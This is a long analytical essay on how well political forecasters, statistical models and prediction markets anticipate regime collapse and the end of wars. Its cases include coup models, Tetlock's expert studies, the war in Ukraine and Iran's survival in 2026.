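Goldstone and colleagues ran a real test of this kind. They imagined an analyst who, starting in 1994, fits the model only to past data, ranks the world's countries by risk two years ahead, and repeats this every year for a decade. The table compares their result with the invented example. A place in the top fifth of the ranking counts as a warning.

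| | True warnings | False alarms | Missed | Correctly left alone | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 32 | 192 | 8 | 768 | 1 in 7 |
| Test on 1995–2004 | 18 | 233 | 3 | 992 | 1 in 14 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but 93% of its warnings were false. This was because outbreaks are rare, not because the model had lost skill. In one of the matched samples, where one country in four was heading for an outbreak, 87% of the highest-scoring tenth went on to have one. In the test on the whole world, the highest-scoring tenth had 14 outbreaks in roughly 125 country-years, or about 11%.

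Even so, a country with a warning was about 24 times as likely to have an outbreak as a country without one (7% versus 0.3%).

Some of the false alarms were probably just early, because a warning counts as false in the test even if the outbreak comes a year later than forecast. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the highest tenth of risk have an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The true shares are probably lower, because those estimates come from the matched samples, in which troubled countries are over-represented.

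The test was also a little easier than real forecasting. The imaginary analyst fitted the model only to past data, but the researchers had chosen its four variables after seeing the whole period up to 2003. Four of the outbreaks were not in the data used to build the model, and it ranked three of them in its top fifth. That result is encouraging, but four cases are too few to settle much.

A forecaster who wants most warnings to come true has to issue far fewer of them. In the invented example, a model that still caught 80% of the falls would have to correctly predict survival for nearly 97% of the regimes that survived before half of its warnings came true. Without such a model, a forecaster can only raise the threshold for a warning, and will then miss more of the falls.

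### A model in which some countries are safe

Beger and colleagues started from a different problem, the wide variation in coup risk between countries. Hardly anyone expects a coup in Sweden, and a model that treats Sweden and Mali as members of one population will misestimate the risk in both and produce a misleading pattern over time.

Suppose half of all countries can never have a coup and the other half have a steady 10% risk each year. The average risk in the first year is 5%. After ten years, most of the risky countries have had a coup. Only about a quarter of the countries that haven't had one are risky, so the average risk among them is 2.6%. No country's risk has changed, but the drop looks like duration dependence, as if countries grew safer with age.

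A split-population model deals with this by making two estimates for each country each month. The first is the chance that the country is at risk at all, which depends on slow-changing factors such as income per head. The second is the chance that a country at risk will have an irregular change that month, given how long it has gone without one. This depends mostly on fast-changing factors such as protests and quarrels inside the government, which the researchers measured from computer-coded news reports.

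Multiplying the two estimates gives the forecast. With made-up numbers, if a country is 90% likely to be at risk, and would then have a 2% chance of a change this month, the forecast is 1.8%. If it were only 1% likely to be at risk, the forecast would be 0.02%.

Nobody can observe whether a country is safe, which is the method's weak point. Beger and colleagues classed a country as at risk throughout any period that ended in an irregular change, and as safe if the period was still running when the data ended. They admit this can be wrong but knew of no alternative. A researcher who applied the rule at the end of 2010 would have classed Egypt, Tunisia and Libya as safe, and the leaders of all three fell in 2011.

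The researchers built seven of these models, each on a different theme, and took a weighted average of their predictions. The weights depended on how well each model had predicted events between January 2010 and April 2012 and how much its predictions differed from the others'. The model of unrest spreading from neighbouring countries got 68% of the weight, while the model of inflation and foreign reserves got less than 1%.

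At the chosen threshold, the combined model caught only about a quarter of the irregular changes, but about half of its warnings came within six months of one. Goldstone's model had caught most outbreaks but also raised many false alarms. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the events and periods differ, but they show how a forecaster can miss fewer events by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse.

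Between May 2012 and March 2014, the combined model classified 99.2% of country-months correctly. Always predicting "no change" would have been correct for 99.8%, because only 8 irregular changes occurred in about 3,770 country-months. A fairer test is whether the model gives a country-month with a change a higher risk than one without. It did so in 84% of such comparisons.

In the spring of 2014, Beger and colleagues used data up to March to forecast each country's chance of an irregular leadership change between April and September. Ukraine ranked first at 28%, followed by Bosnia at 19% and Yemen at 10%. Thailand was fifth at 6%, and its army seized power in May. The twenty highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, so the researchers expected roughly one such change among those twenty countries. Even Ukraine, which had lost a president and Crimea in the previous few months, had an estimated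 72% chance of avoiding one.

### Political experts

Experts know things that no dataset contains, but this seems to help them less than one might expect. The main evidence is Philip Tetlock's study of almost 20 years, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins (*Expert Political judgment*), Tetlock gave each participant three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The participant rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10, so we can read them as probabilities.

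Tetlock's study collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. About 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not. These figures cover elections and economic growth as well as the fate of governments, so they don't measure how often a supposedly impossible collapse occurs.

The reviewer adds that the experts did little better than a "dart-throwing chimp", a comparison that many readers took from the study. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects this reading. It says the study never showed that experts were as bad as random guessers, only that experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating a rule that simply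 projects the base rate, including on how often leaders lose office. This second finding is more damaging to collapse predictions, because a leader's loss of office is fairly close to the fall of a regime and the rule requires no knowledge of the country.

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their failures. A common defence was that the forecast had been wrong only about the timing, as Ehud Barak could say of his predictions about Assad. Sometimes this is fair, since an early warning about a fragile country is better than none. But it concedes that the date was wrong, and the date may have been the only part of the forecast anyone could act on.

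In a smaller study, Tetlock did fix long periods in advance. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely certain events were within 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the answers. Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 respectively. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes, which are closer to state collapse. Specialists scored 0.097 on these and non-specialists 0.092, which is no real difference.

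Both groups still beat the base rate on borders, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated that rate from the actual outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in 1997. These forecasts therefore showed some skill, but specialists showed no more than the other group.

Forecasts of border change were too low on average, clearly so for the five-year period, and people who study secession differed little from the others. But both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. The samples were small and the participants had to answer quickly. They also had to answer in steps of 10%, rounding anything below 5% down to zero, which may partly explain why the border forecasts were too low.

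Asking about several periods also shows that people often raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. Someone who gives a regime a 50% chance of falling within five years should, if the risk is steady, give it 75% within ten years and 97% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues give 50%, 60% and 60% as an example of answers that rise too little. These answers imply that a regime that survives ten years has no chance of falling in the next fifteen, which few people who predict a collapse would accept.

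### Tournaments and prediction markets

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a series of forecasting tournaments. Over four years, five university teams competed to find the best way to get accurate probabilities from crowds. Thousands of volunteers on Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, made more than a million forecasts about over 500 events. One question asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The organisers graded forecasts with Brier scores, which require numerical probabilities, so forecasters got no credit for vague warnings.

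Tetlock said in a class on forecasting (Edge, 2015) that putting forecasters into teams improved their accuracy about as much as letting them trade in a prediction market. Teams of "superforecasters", the people with the best earlier records, did much better than ordinary teams or prediction markets. Tetlock's team gave its forecasters training and taught them how to question one another without giving offence.

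The tournaments are good evidence that some people forecast politics better than others and that practice and teamwork help, but weaker evidence about how well anyone can forecast the fall of regimes. A four-year contest can't show whether anyone can forecast ten or twenty years ahead, and a contest with few collapses mostly rewards people for predicting no change. The same limits apply to later tournaments that included questions about AI.

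In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. If a "Yes" contract costs 5 cents, traders are putting the chance at roughly 5%. Most questions about coups and revolutions should end in "No", so a run of "No" results doesn't by itself show that traders overestimated the risk. The share that should end in "No" depends on the event and the length of the period. The table shows this by treating each country or case in the studies above as one question.

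| Question | Source | Period | Share of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the leadership change irregularly? | Beger and colleagues | 1 month | 99.8% |
| Will the leadership change irregularly? | Beger and colleagues | 1 year | 98% |
| Will instability break out? | Goldstone and colleagues | 1 year | 98% |
| Will this military regime fall? | Geddes and colleagues | 1 year | 87% |
| Will this country openly become a nuclear power? | Tetlock and colleagues | 25 years | 88% |
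| Will this border change or this region secede? | Tetlock and colleagues | 25 years | 77% |

Tetlock chose the cases in the last two rows because a change seemed at least possible, but most of the answers were still "No" after 25 years.

To show that prices were wrong, we would have to test their calibration by comparing the share of questions that ended in "No" with the share that the prices implied, separately for contracts at each price. Suppose "Yes" contracts on 1,000 events cost 5 cents each. If 950 of the events don't happen, the prices were right, and someone who bought every "No" at 95 cents breaks even. If 980 don't happen, traders overestimated the danger by a factor of two and a half, and the same buyer makes about 3%. Nearly all the questions end in "No" in both cases, so a high share of "No" doesn't by itself show that the prices were wrong.

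Prices of contracts with distant deadlines need a further correction. Suppose the deadline is a year away and a savings account pays 4%. A trader who buys "No" at 96 cents, certain of being right, earns about as much as the bank would have paid. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, traders therefore have little reason to push the price of "Yes" below 4 cents, even if the event is impossible. A price of a few cents on a collapse next year may contain hardly any information about the chance of collapse.

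Checking whether low prices are accurate also takes many contracts. Suppose 100 independent contracts cost 4 cents each and at most one of the events happens. That would occur about 9% of the time if the price were right and about 40% of the time if the true chance were only 2%, so it would favour the lower figure without proving it. Contracts on a single regime with different deadlines, such as those on Iran in 2026, provide even less evidence because one revolution could decide many of them at once. Many "No" results from one country may therefore amount to little more than a single test.

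## Why do wars outlast forecasts of their end?

Forecasts about wars are easier to check than forecasts about regimes, because a war's start and end are usually clearer and researchers have listed most of the wars of the past two centuries. Political scientists who study conflict termination (when, how and why wars end) have found that most wars between states are short, but those that don't end early tend to last much longer than anyone expected.

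### How long wars last

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the analyst Benjamin Jensen looked up how long earlier wars had lasted. CSIS's *How Does It End?* gives his results, based on Uppsala Conflict Data Program records going back to 1946. Of the wars between states, 26% ended in less than 30 days and another 25% in less than a year. The remaining half lasted over a decade on average.

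These shares imply that the hazard rate, a war's chance of ending in a given month, falls steeply as the war goes on. A war had a 26% chance of ending in its first month. Of every 74 wars that lasted longer, 25 ended in the next eleven months, or about 4% a month. Wars that lasted more than a year went on to average over a decade in length, which implies a chance of less than 1% a month.

The Stimson Center's *Ending the War in Ukraine* (2024) warned that conventional wars which outlast their first year go on for over a decade on average. That was probably too gloomy for wars as intense as the one in Ukraine. The Uppsala data include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, according to Abroad Review's *how do wars end*, a 2026 literature review. Many of the long wars in Jensen's figures had dwindled to sporadic clashes. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, used a list of 103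 wars in which the median war killed 8,600 soldiers. Half of those wars ended within 120 days, the mean was 419 days, and only 28% lasted more than a year. Even if all the shorter wars had taken no time at all, the long ones would have averaged only about four years.

Forecasters who predict that a war will "end this year" also need to say whether a ceasefire counts and how long it has to hold. Sweijs and Bertolini, in *How Wars End*, report that only about a fifth of wars since 1945 had a decisive outcome, while almost a third ended in a ceasefire and a sixth in a peace agreement. Abroad Review counts 72 endings between 1946 and 2023, and in 18 of them the fighting resumed within ten years.

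Civil wars last much longer than wars between states. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon, 2004) examines 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. A quarter lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least twelve. Allowing for the 25 still going on, Fearon estimated a median duration of about seven years and a mean of about eleven.

The civil wars in progress in 1999 had already lasted almost 16 years on average. That is longer than the typical civil war lasts, because short wars soon end and drop out of the news. Someone who judged civil wars only by the ones in the newspapers would think that civil wars hardly ever end.

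### Quick wars and slow wars

A mixture of quick and slow wars is enough to make the hazard rate fall, just as a mixture of safe and risky countries was with coups. A falling rate therefore doesn't prove that a war becomes harder to end as it goes on.

Suppose that half of all wars are quick ones with a 30% chance of ending each month, and the other half are slow ones with a 2% chance. Nobody can tell at the start which kind a new war is, so the chance that it ends in the first month is the average of the two, 16%. The quick wars then end and the slow ones remain. After twelve months, 0.7 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 1.4%, of the quick wars are still going, compared with 78% of the slow ones. Nearly all the surviving wars are therefore slow, and their average chance of ending in the next month is

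0.017 × 30% + 0.983 × 2% ≈ 2.5%

| Months since the start | Wars still going | Share of these that are quick | Chance of ending in the next month | Chance of ending in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 64% | 27% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 6 | 50% | 12% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 12 | 40% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 13% |
| 24 | 31% | under 0.1% | 2.0% | 11% |

At the outbreak of such a war, a forecaster who gives it an even chance of ending within six months is exactly right, and the forecast was still a good one if the war goes on. But a forecaster who gives it an even chance of ending within the next six months a year later is overstating the chance by a factor of four. This forecaster is treating the war as if it had just begun, although a war that has lasted a year is probably one that is slow to end.

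Fearon's data on civil wars show this effect. He sorted the wars by length, then looked for features that the short ones or the long ones shared, and found five. Some wars have more than one.

| Kind of civil war | Number | Estimated median (years) | Estimated mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a coup or a popular revolution | 22 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| In Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union | 13 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
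| Against a colonial power | 13 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Minority against settlers or a state that exploits its land | 21 | 23.2 | 33.7 |
| Rebels live off contraband such as cocaine or diamonds | 17 | 28.1 | 48.2 |

When Fearon treated all 128 wars alike, they became slightly less likely to end with each passing year. After he allowed for the five features, the pattern reversed, and he estimated that a war of a given kind is about 60% more likely to end at ten years than at one. The slight fall in the overall rate therefore came from the mix of wars, not from individual wars becoming harder to end.

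But Fearon chose the features after seeing how long the wars had lasted, so they were bound to fit well. He writes that he should have set aside a third or a half of the wars to test the pattern. The estimates for the longest wars are also rough, because 10 of the 17 contraband wars had not ended.

A forecaster would do better still by telling short wars from long ones at the start. In 1996, the political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam built a statistical model to predict how long wars between states last. They found that military and strategic conditions mattered most, and domestic politics somewhat less. In *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009), they corrected the accuracy figures they had first reported, but the model still made clearly smaller errors than a naive forecast.

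How long a war lasts depends partly on how the armies fight. Weisiger, who reused many of Bennett and Stam's codings, found that wars of rapid manoeuvre tend to be short and guerrilla wars long. This helps a forecaster only as long as the armies keep fighting in the same way. In Iraq in 2003, American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, but the guerrilla war that followed lasted for years. A forecast that assumed rapid manoeuvre would have been right about the invasion but would have badly underestimated the length of the war.

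### Misjudged chances

Weisiger objects that models like Bennett and Stam's don't explain why leaders decide to settle or to fight on. The oldest of the four main explanations is that both sides expect to do well.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war brings losses to both sides. If two governments agreed on how a war would turn out, both would gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it, and a war would cause each side losses worth 10% of the territory. Fighting is then worth 40% of the territory to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40%.

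Now suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each will insist on at least 60%, so no split can satisfy both. In general, a deal is impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% plus the combined costs of the war.

The two governments can't settle which side is stronger by sharing information, because each keeps its plans secret and gains by exaggerating its strength. Battle results are harder to fake, so the two estimates move closer together as the fighting continues, until a deal is possible. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had also blamed wars on such over-optimism in 1973.

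If this is right, heavy fighting should lead to earlier settlements, because both sides learn more each month. Weisiger found that wars with a higher death rate, relative to population, were shorter. But some of them may have been short because one army was destroyed, which has nothing to do with learning. When Weisiger looked only at how quickly wars reached a settlement, the link was no longer statistically significant. It was significant again when the analysis allowed for large shifts in power before the war, but only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence.

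Misjudgement explains short wars well but long ones poorly. If most wars start because of misjudgement and fighting soon corrects it, many should end within months, and many do. But Fearon argues that after many years of civil war, it is implausible that both sides still overrate their chances so much that they can't make a deal.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Two enemies may agree about who is stronger today and still be unable to settle, because each fears what the other will do later. A peace deal often requires one side to disarm or give up a strong position, and the other side could then attack again on better terms. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger has the same worry even if neither side disarms. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fighting doesn't solve commitment problems in the way it corrects misjudgements, so wars caused by them should last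 longer than wars caused by misjudgement.

To test this, Weisiger measured how much the balance of power between the two sides shifted in the ten years before each war, using figures on armies, population and industry. After a small shift, the model predicts a median length of under two months, and about 6% of wars last more than a year. After a large shift, the median is about half a year, and more than a third of wars last more than a year.

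Large shifts in power made settlement slower but conquest more likely. Weisiger estimates that the chance of a war ending in conquest rises from about 5% after a small shift to more than 50% after a large one. A state that fears decline has reason to gamble on an attack that may bring quick victory or disaster. A forecaster who correctly spots a commitment problem should therefore expect either a long war or the sudden collapse of one army, and be less confident of a compromise.

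This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the learning theory, but it is indirect because it uses past shifts in power as a stand-in for fear of future ones. The measure misses the Crimean War, in which Britain feared something Russia had not yet done, and gives a high score to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, where Weisiger found no clear sign of such fear. The link with longer wars is also not statistically significant when the other variables are left out of the model.

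In rare cases, one side decides that its enemy is aggressive by nature and so will break any agreement. Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil in 1864 because he feared that Brazil and Argentina would swallow up his country. Weisiger argues that Brazil had no such plan, so its emperor saw the attack as proof that López was a menace and refused to negotiate with him. López became willing to talk once Brazil and its allies forced their way into Paraguay, but Brazil fought on until his death in 1870. By some estimates, the war killed up to two-thirds of Paraguay's people.

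The problem is usually worse in civil wars. *Civil war termination* (2013) points out that states keep their armies after a peace deal, whereas rebels often have to disband theirs and then depend on the government's goodwill. Fearon uses this to explain why minorities fight so long against settlers from the majority group. The government could end the war by promising the region autonomy, but both sides know that it will face pressure to let in more settlers once it is strong again.

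### Leaders who fear defeat

The person who decides whether to stop fighting may have more to lose from defeat than the country does. The first two explanations leave this out because they treat each country as a single decision-maker.

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argues that whether leaders quit a losing war depends on the type of regime. Democratic leaders get out quickly to appease voters, and autocrats do the same so that their enemies at home can't overthrow them. Leaders of mixed regimes, which contain several competing groups but shut much of the population out of power, are the most likely to fight on, because they see little extra risk in continuing and the war might still turn in their favour.

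Weisiger tested this on 77 wars and found no support. When losing, partly democratic regimes fought about as long as full autocracies, while democracies settled sooner than either. This suggests that voters and institutions can force a leader to stop fighting.

Other researchers look at the leader's personal responsibility for the war. Sarah Croco's *Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders who took their country into a war are much more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win it. Prorok (2013) argues that leaders who bear responsibility for a civil war prolong it when they are losing, in the hope of reversing their losses. But Abroad Review, citing later work by Croco and Jessica Weeks, suggests that some leaders who would suffer most from defeat may accept a wider range of peace terms. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people at home would treat a compromise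 as a defeat, and a forecaster would need to know that in advance to use this theory.

### Supplies from outside

Forecasts that one side will soon be exhausted usually compare its losses with what it has left. The comparison is misleading if outsiders replace the losses, much as foreign aid helped North Korea survive after the famine.

Fearon's contraband wars give some support to this explanation. Wars in which rebels could sell drugs or gems had an estimated median length of 28 years, compared with six for the rest. But the length of a war may partly explain the smuggling, since Fearon suspects any rebel group that survives long enough will eventually enter the drug trade. Smuggling money also differs from a foreign government's help because the government can decide to stop providing it.

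Weisiger found no clear link between the number of countries in a war and its length. This is weak evidence against the idea that wars last longer when more countries are involved, because the count covers only the main combatants and leaves out countries that only send weapons or money.

Outside support can also renew uncertainty that fighting had reduced. Abroad Review points out that when a third country backs one side, both enemies have to guess how long the support will last, and the backer has a reason to exaggerate its resolve. After years of fighting, two armies may know each other's strength well and still disagree about what support a foreign parliament will approve.

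### Forecasts about the war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people expected the war to be "short and decisive", as people had in 1914, according to Foreign Affairs' *How Wars Don’t End*. In Jensen's figures, about half of wars ended within a year, so it was reasonable to give this one an even chance of doing so. Forecasting a quick victory was much bolder. Only 26% of wars ended within a month, and 44% of those ended in a ceasefire or a peace agreement, so one side won within the first month in at most 15% of all wars.

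Anyone who used Russia's earlier short campaigns to predict the length of the war in Ukraine had already assumed that Ukraine would not put up a long fight. Jensen listed Soviet and Russian campaigns that lasted two days in Czechoslovakia in 1968, 13 days in Georgia in 2008 and three months in Finland in 1939–40, all examples of what he called punitive campaigns. The list left out the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which lasted nine years.

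Jensen warned that the best opportunity for diplomacy would shrink after the first 30 days. He used the figures well here, by telling policymakers how their expectations should change if the war went on.

Hopes then turned to a Ukrainian victory. For two years there were calls to help Ukraine take back all its territory, but its counteroffensive in summer 2023 failed to break the deadlock, according to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard. By then total victory looked increasingly unrealistic. The centre calculated that at the previous year's pace, Ukraine would not free all its land until well after 2100. That calculation shows how slow the advance had become, but it is no better as a forecast than "a few weeks", because front lines can stay still for years and then move quickly.

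Other observers expected heavy losses to make Russia stop fighting. CSIS's *Russia's War in Ukraine* estimated in 2025 that Russian casualties were close to a million, and that Russia was losing 100 to 150 soldiers for each square kilometre it gained. The Trump administration and many analysts assumed that Russia should want to end such a war, but CSIS found little sign that the losses had changed the Kremlin's aims. We can't predict when a government will give in from high losses, or from other signs of fragility, unless we know how much it is willing to bear.

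In November 2025, Donald Trump gave Ukraine until Thanksgiving to accept a 28-point peace plan. *The Beginning of the End of the Ukraine-Russia War*, an article published the day before the deadline, was more cautious than its title. Trump had already said the deadline was not a hard one, explaining that "if things are working well, you tend to extend the deadlines". The article added that people also extend them when things are going badly. Negotiators set deadlines partly to put pressure on the other side, so a deadline is poor evidence of when they expect a deal.

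A year later, negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. Afterwards Davyd Arakhamia, a member of the Ukrainian delegation, said the talks could produce a result before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). The war had then lasted more than four and a half years. If wars that have lasted that long have a 1% or 2% chance of ending each month, the chance that this one would end by New Year was about 2% or 3%. The talks are a good reason for a higher estimate, but Arakhamia gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with almost any.

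The talks had led to a large prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). In early December, European, Ukrainian and American officials met to agree on a common position. The European Commission said they were "fully prepared" for peace talks with Russia (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round that year, but that it was too early to say the process had stalled.

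Misjudgement alone is unlikely to have kept the war in Ukraine going for so long. By the end of 2023, Russia had failed to win quickly and Ukraine had failed to break through, which gave both sides plenty of chances to correct their expectations. The dispute over security guarantees points to a commitment problem. In December 2025, Ukraine asked for robust guarantees as well as a non-aggression agreement with Russia. The United States offered guarantees for 15 years, and President Zelensky wanted 30 to 50, according to Abroad Review. He would have little reason to ask for decades of protection if he trusted Russia to keep its word.

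Outside support also gave both sides a reason to wait. In 2024 the Belfer Center noted that Russia hoped to gain from the American election that November. Two years later Ukraine hoped for more American military aid. *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Zelensky planned to request it from a new Congress under Democratic control, which would meet on 3 January 2027. Putin's personal responsibility for the invasion also fits the third explanation, but a leader who expected to win would fight on too.

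The war could still end soon. If its chance of ending each month is 2%, like that of the slow wars in the example, it has about a one in five chance of ending within a year and an even chance of lasting almost three more years.

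## Why do regimes under severe strain stay in power?

In the first half of 2026, Iran's government faced mass protests, an air war with the United States and Israel, and the killing of its supreme leader. It was still in power in early December. Traders had put odds on its fall, and US intelligence analysts had explained before the war why they expected it to last. We can therefore check the analysts' reasoning as well as both forecasts.

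### Iran in 2026

Protests over the economy began in Iran in late December 2025 and peaked in January. The security forces crushed them and killed thousands of people, according to rights groups cited in Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026). On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, reportedly told President Trump that the Islamic Republic was ready to fall. Israel planned to kill Iran's leaders, bomb the country for several days and then encourage Iranians to revolt.

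The attack began on 28 February, and the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with other senior officials and commanders. An interim council took over the next day. On 8 March the leading clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. The most intense phase of the war lasted about 40 days, and there was no national uprising.

In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the fighting continued. By July American analysts thought the two countries were stuck "between peace and war", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). On 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, occasional strikes by both sides and an American blockade of Iran's ports.

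Trump said during the war that killing so many leaders was already a regime change. By the definition used here, the regime did not collapse, because the same institutions chose the new leader under the existing rules and kept control of the country.

### What traders and intelligence analysts expected

The table gives prices from Polymarket, a prediction market. The January prices come from Crowdfund Insider's *Active Betting on Iran Regime Change on Polymarket* (2026), the March price from PolyPulse's *Will the Iranian regime fall before 2027?*, and the others from Arab News' *How long can Iran’s regime fight on?* (2026).

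| Event | Date of price | Deadline | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khamenei leaves office | Mid-January | 31 January 2026 | 18% | No |
| Khamenei leaves office | Mid-January | 31 March 2026 | 29% | Killed 28 February |
| Khamenei leaves office | Mid-January | 30 June 2026 | 45% | Killed 28 February |
| Regime falls | 28 February | 30 June 2026 | 41% | No |
| Regime falls | 8 June | 30 June 2026 | 1% | No |
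| Regime falls | 28 February | End of 2027 (probably 2026) | 55% | Still in power on 7 December |
| Regime falls | About 12 March | 31 December 2026 | 32.5% | Still in power on 7 December |
| Regime falls | 8 June | End of 2027 (probably 2026) | 13% | Still in power on 7 December |

Arab News gives the later deadline as the end of 2027, probably because it misread a contract on whether the regime would fall "before 2027", which PolyPulse lists as expiring on 31 December 2026. The 13% in June implied a risk of about 22% a year if it covered only the rest of 2026. If it ran to the end of 2027, it implied about 9% a year, not far above the 7% that Geddes and colleagues' figures imply for the average dictatorship.

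On either reading, the traders learned something from the spring. On 28 February they gave the regime a 59% chance of surviving until the end of June and a 45% chance of surviving until the later deadline. Together these prices imply that if it got through June, its chance of falling after that would be

1 − 0.45 / 0.59 ≈ 24%

By 8 June the same calculation gave 12%. Traders had halved their estimate of the remaining danger, which the passing of time alone would not have justified.

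The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write joint assessments for the American spy agencies, finished the intelligence forecast about a week before the war. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026), the council considered both a narrow campaign against Iran's leaders and a broader assault on its institutions. In both cases it expected the clerics and commanders to respond to Khamenei's death by following procedures designed to keep power in the same hands, and it thought the divided opposition was unlikely to take over. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reports the same finding from two sources of its own.

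"Unlikely" is a weaker claim than the headlines suggested. American intelligence agencies normally use the word for chances from 20% to 45%. If the council used it in that sense, its forecast was compatible with the 41% chance that traders gave for a fall by June. The council deserves more credit for its reasons, since a succession under the existing rules followed within nine days and the opposition stayed divided. But the council does not seem to have considered an invasion by American ground troops or a Kurdish rebellion armed from abroad, so Iran's survival is little evidence about the effect of either.

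### What held the regime together

A crowd can rarely defeat an army that is willing to shoot, so the first question is whether soldiers will obey. A soldier who refuses an order alone will probably be punished, but is fairly safe if everyone else refuses too. As long as soldiers expect one another to obey, obeying is safer, even for those who dislike the government. Iran's rulers also have a second army, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which exists to protect the regime and controls a large militia. These forces had fired on crowds in January, weeks before the war. That was the best available evidence of what they would do in March, and it suggested that the regime would survive.

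Their commanders had little reason to change sides. The Guards own large businesses, and many officers could expect to lose their property, and perhaps their lives, under a new government. On the first day of the war, Trump promised immunity to those who laid down their weapons and death to those who did not, but he could not guarantee how a future Iranian government would treat them. This is the same commitment problem that keeps enemies from settling a war. The strikes also killed some of the people who might have made a deal, as Trump later acknowledged.

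Iran's elite disagreed over who should lead the system, but not over whether to keep it. The Guards pushed for Mojtaba Khamenei, while other powerful figures, including the security chief Ali Larijani, resisted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Outsiders can easily mistake such a quarrel for the start of a split.

The regime's opponents had the harder problem of coordinating when to act. Millions of people may have wanted the government gone without any of them having a good moment to act. A protester is much safer in a crowd of a million than in a crowd of a hundred, so people need to know when others will come out. Organisations and trusted leaders can tell them, but the government had spent decades breaking these up, and during the war it also shut down the internet. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, told supporters to stay at home until his "final call", and Trump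 told Iranians to take shelter until the bombing was over. Thomas Juneau, a political scientist quoted by Pakistan Today, says infighting among the exiles grew worse.

To stay in power, a regime has to pay the people who protect it. When its income falls, it can cut spending on everyone else first, so a country can become much poorer before its soldiers go unpaid. Iran earns much of its foreign currency from oil shipped through the Persian Gulf, so the American blockade threatened the regime's ability to pay its forces more directly than did the fall in living standards that had set off the January protests.

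Foreign support can replace lost income or soldiers. Before the war, China bought most of Iran's oil exports, which weakened American sanctions. China and Russia condemned the attempt to overthrow Iran's government, but neither fought to defend it, and Iranian forces kept control at home. Assad had depended much more on foreign support. By late 2024, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had weakened Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, so nobody rescued Assad's army.

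A government under sanctions also adapts to them. Iran had spent decades building a network of middlemen, smuggling routes and tankers that hide where their oil comes from. The people who run this trade profit from it, so sanctions can give them an interest in the regime's survival.

The cohesion of the security forces and the weakness of the opposition were visible throughout 2026. Vahid Pourostad treats both as central in *Why has the Islamic Republic not yet fallen?* (Radio Farda, 2026), arguing that discontent has repeatedly outgrown the government's ability to persuade people, but never when the leadership split or the machinery of repression failed. The contribution of money and foreign support is harder to judge, because outsiders see little of Iran's wartime budget.

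### Do bombing and sanctions topple governments?

Air attacks alone have a poor record of bringing governments down. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) examined some thirty strategic air campaigns and found that bombing civilians hardly ever made a government give in. Bombing worked mainly when it ruined the enemy's military plans, usually in combination with a threat on the ground. Pape also doubted that killing leaders was effective. Air power helped overthrow governments in Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011, but both countries had armed opponents on the ground to take territory. Iran in March 2026 had no such force near Tehran.

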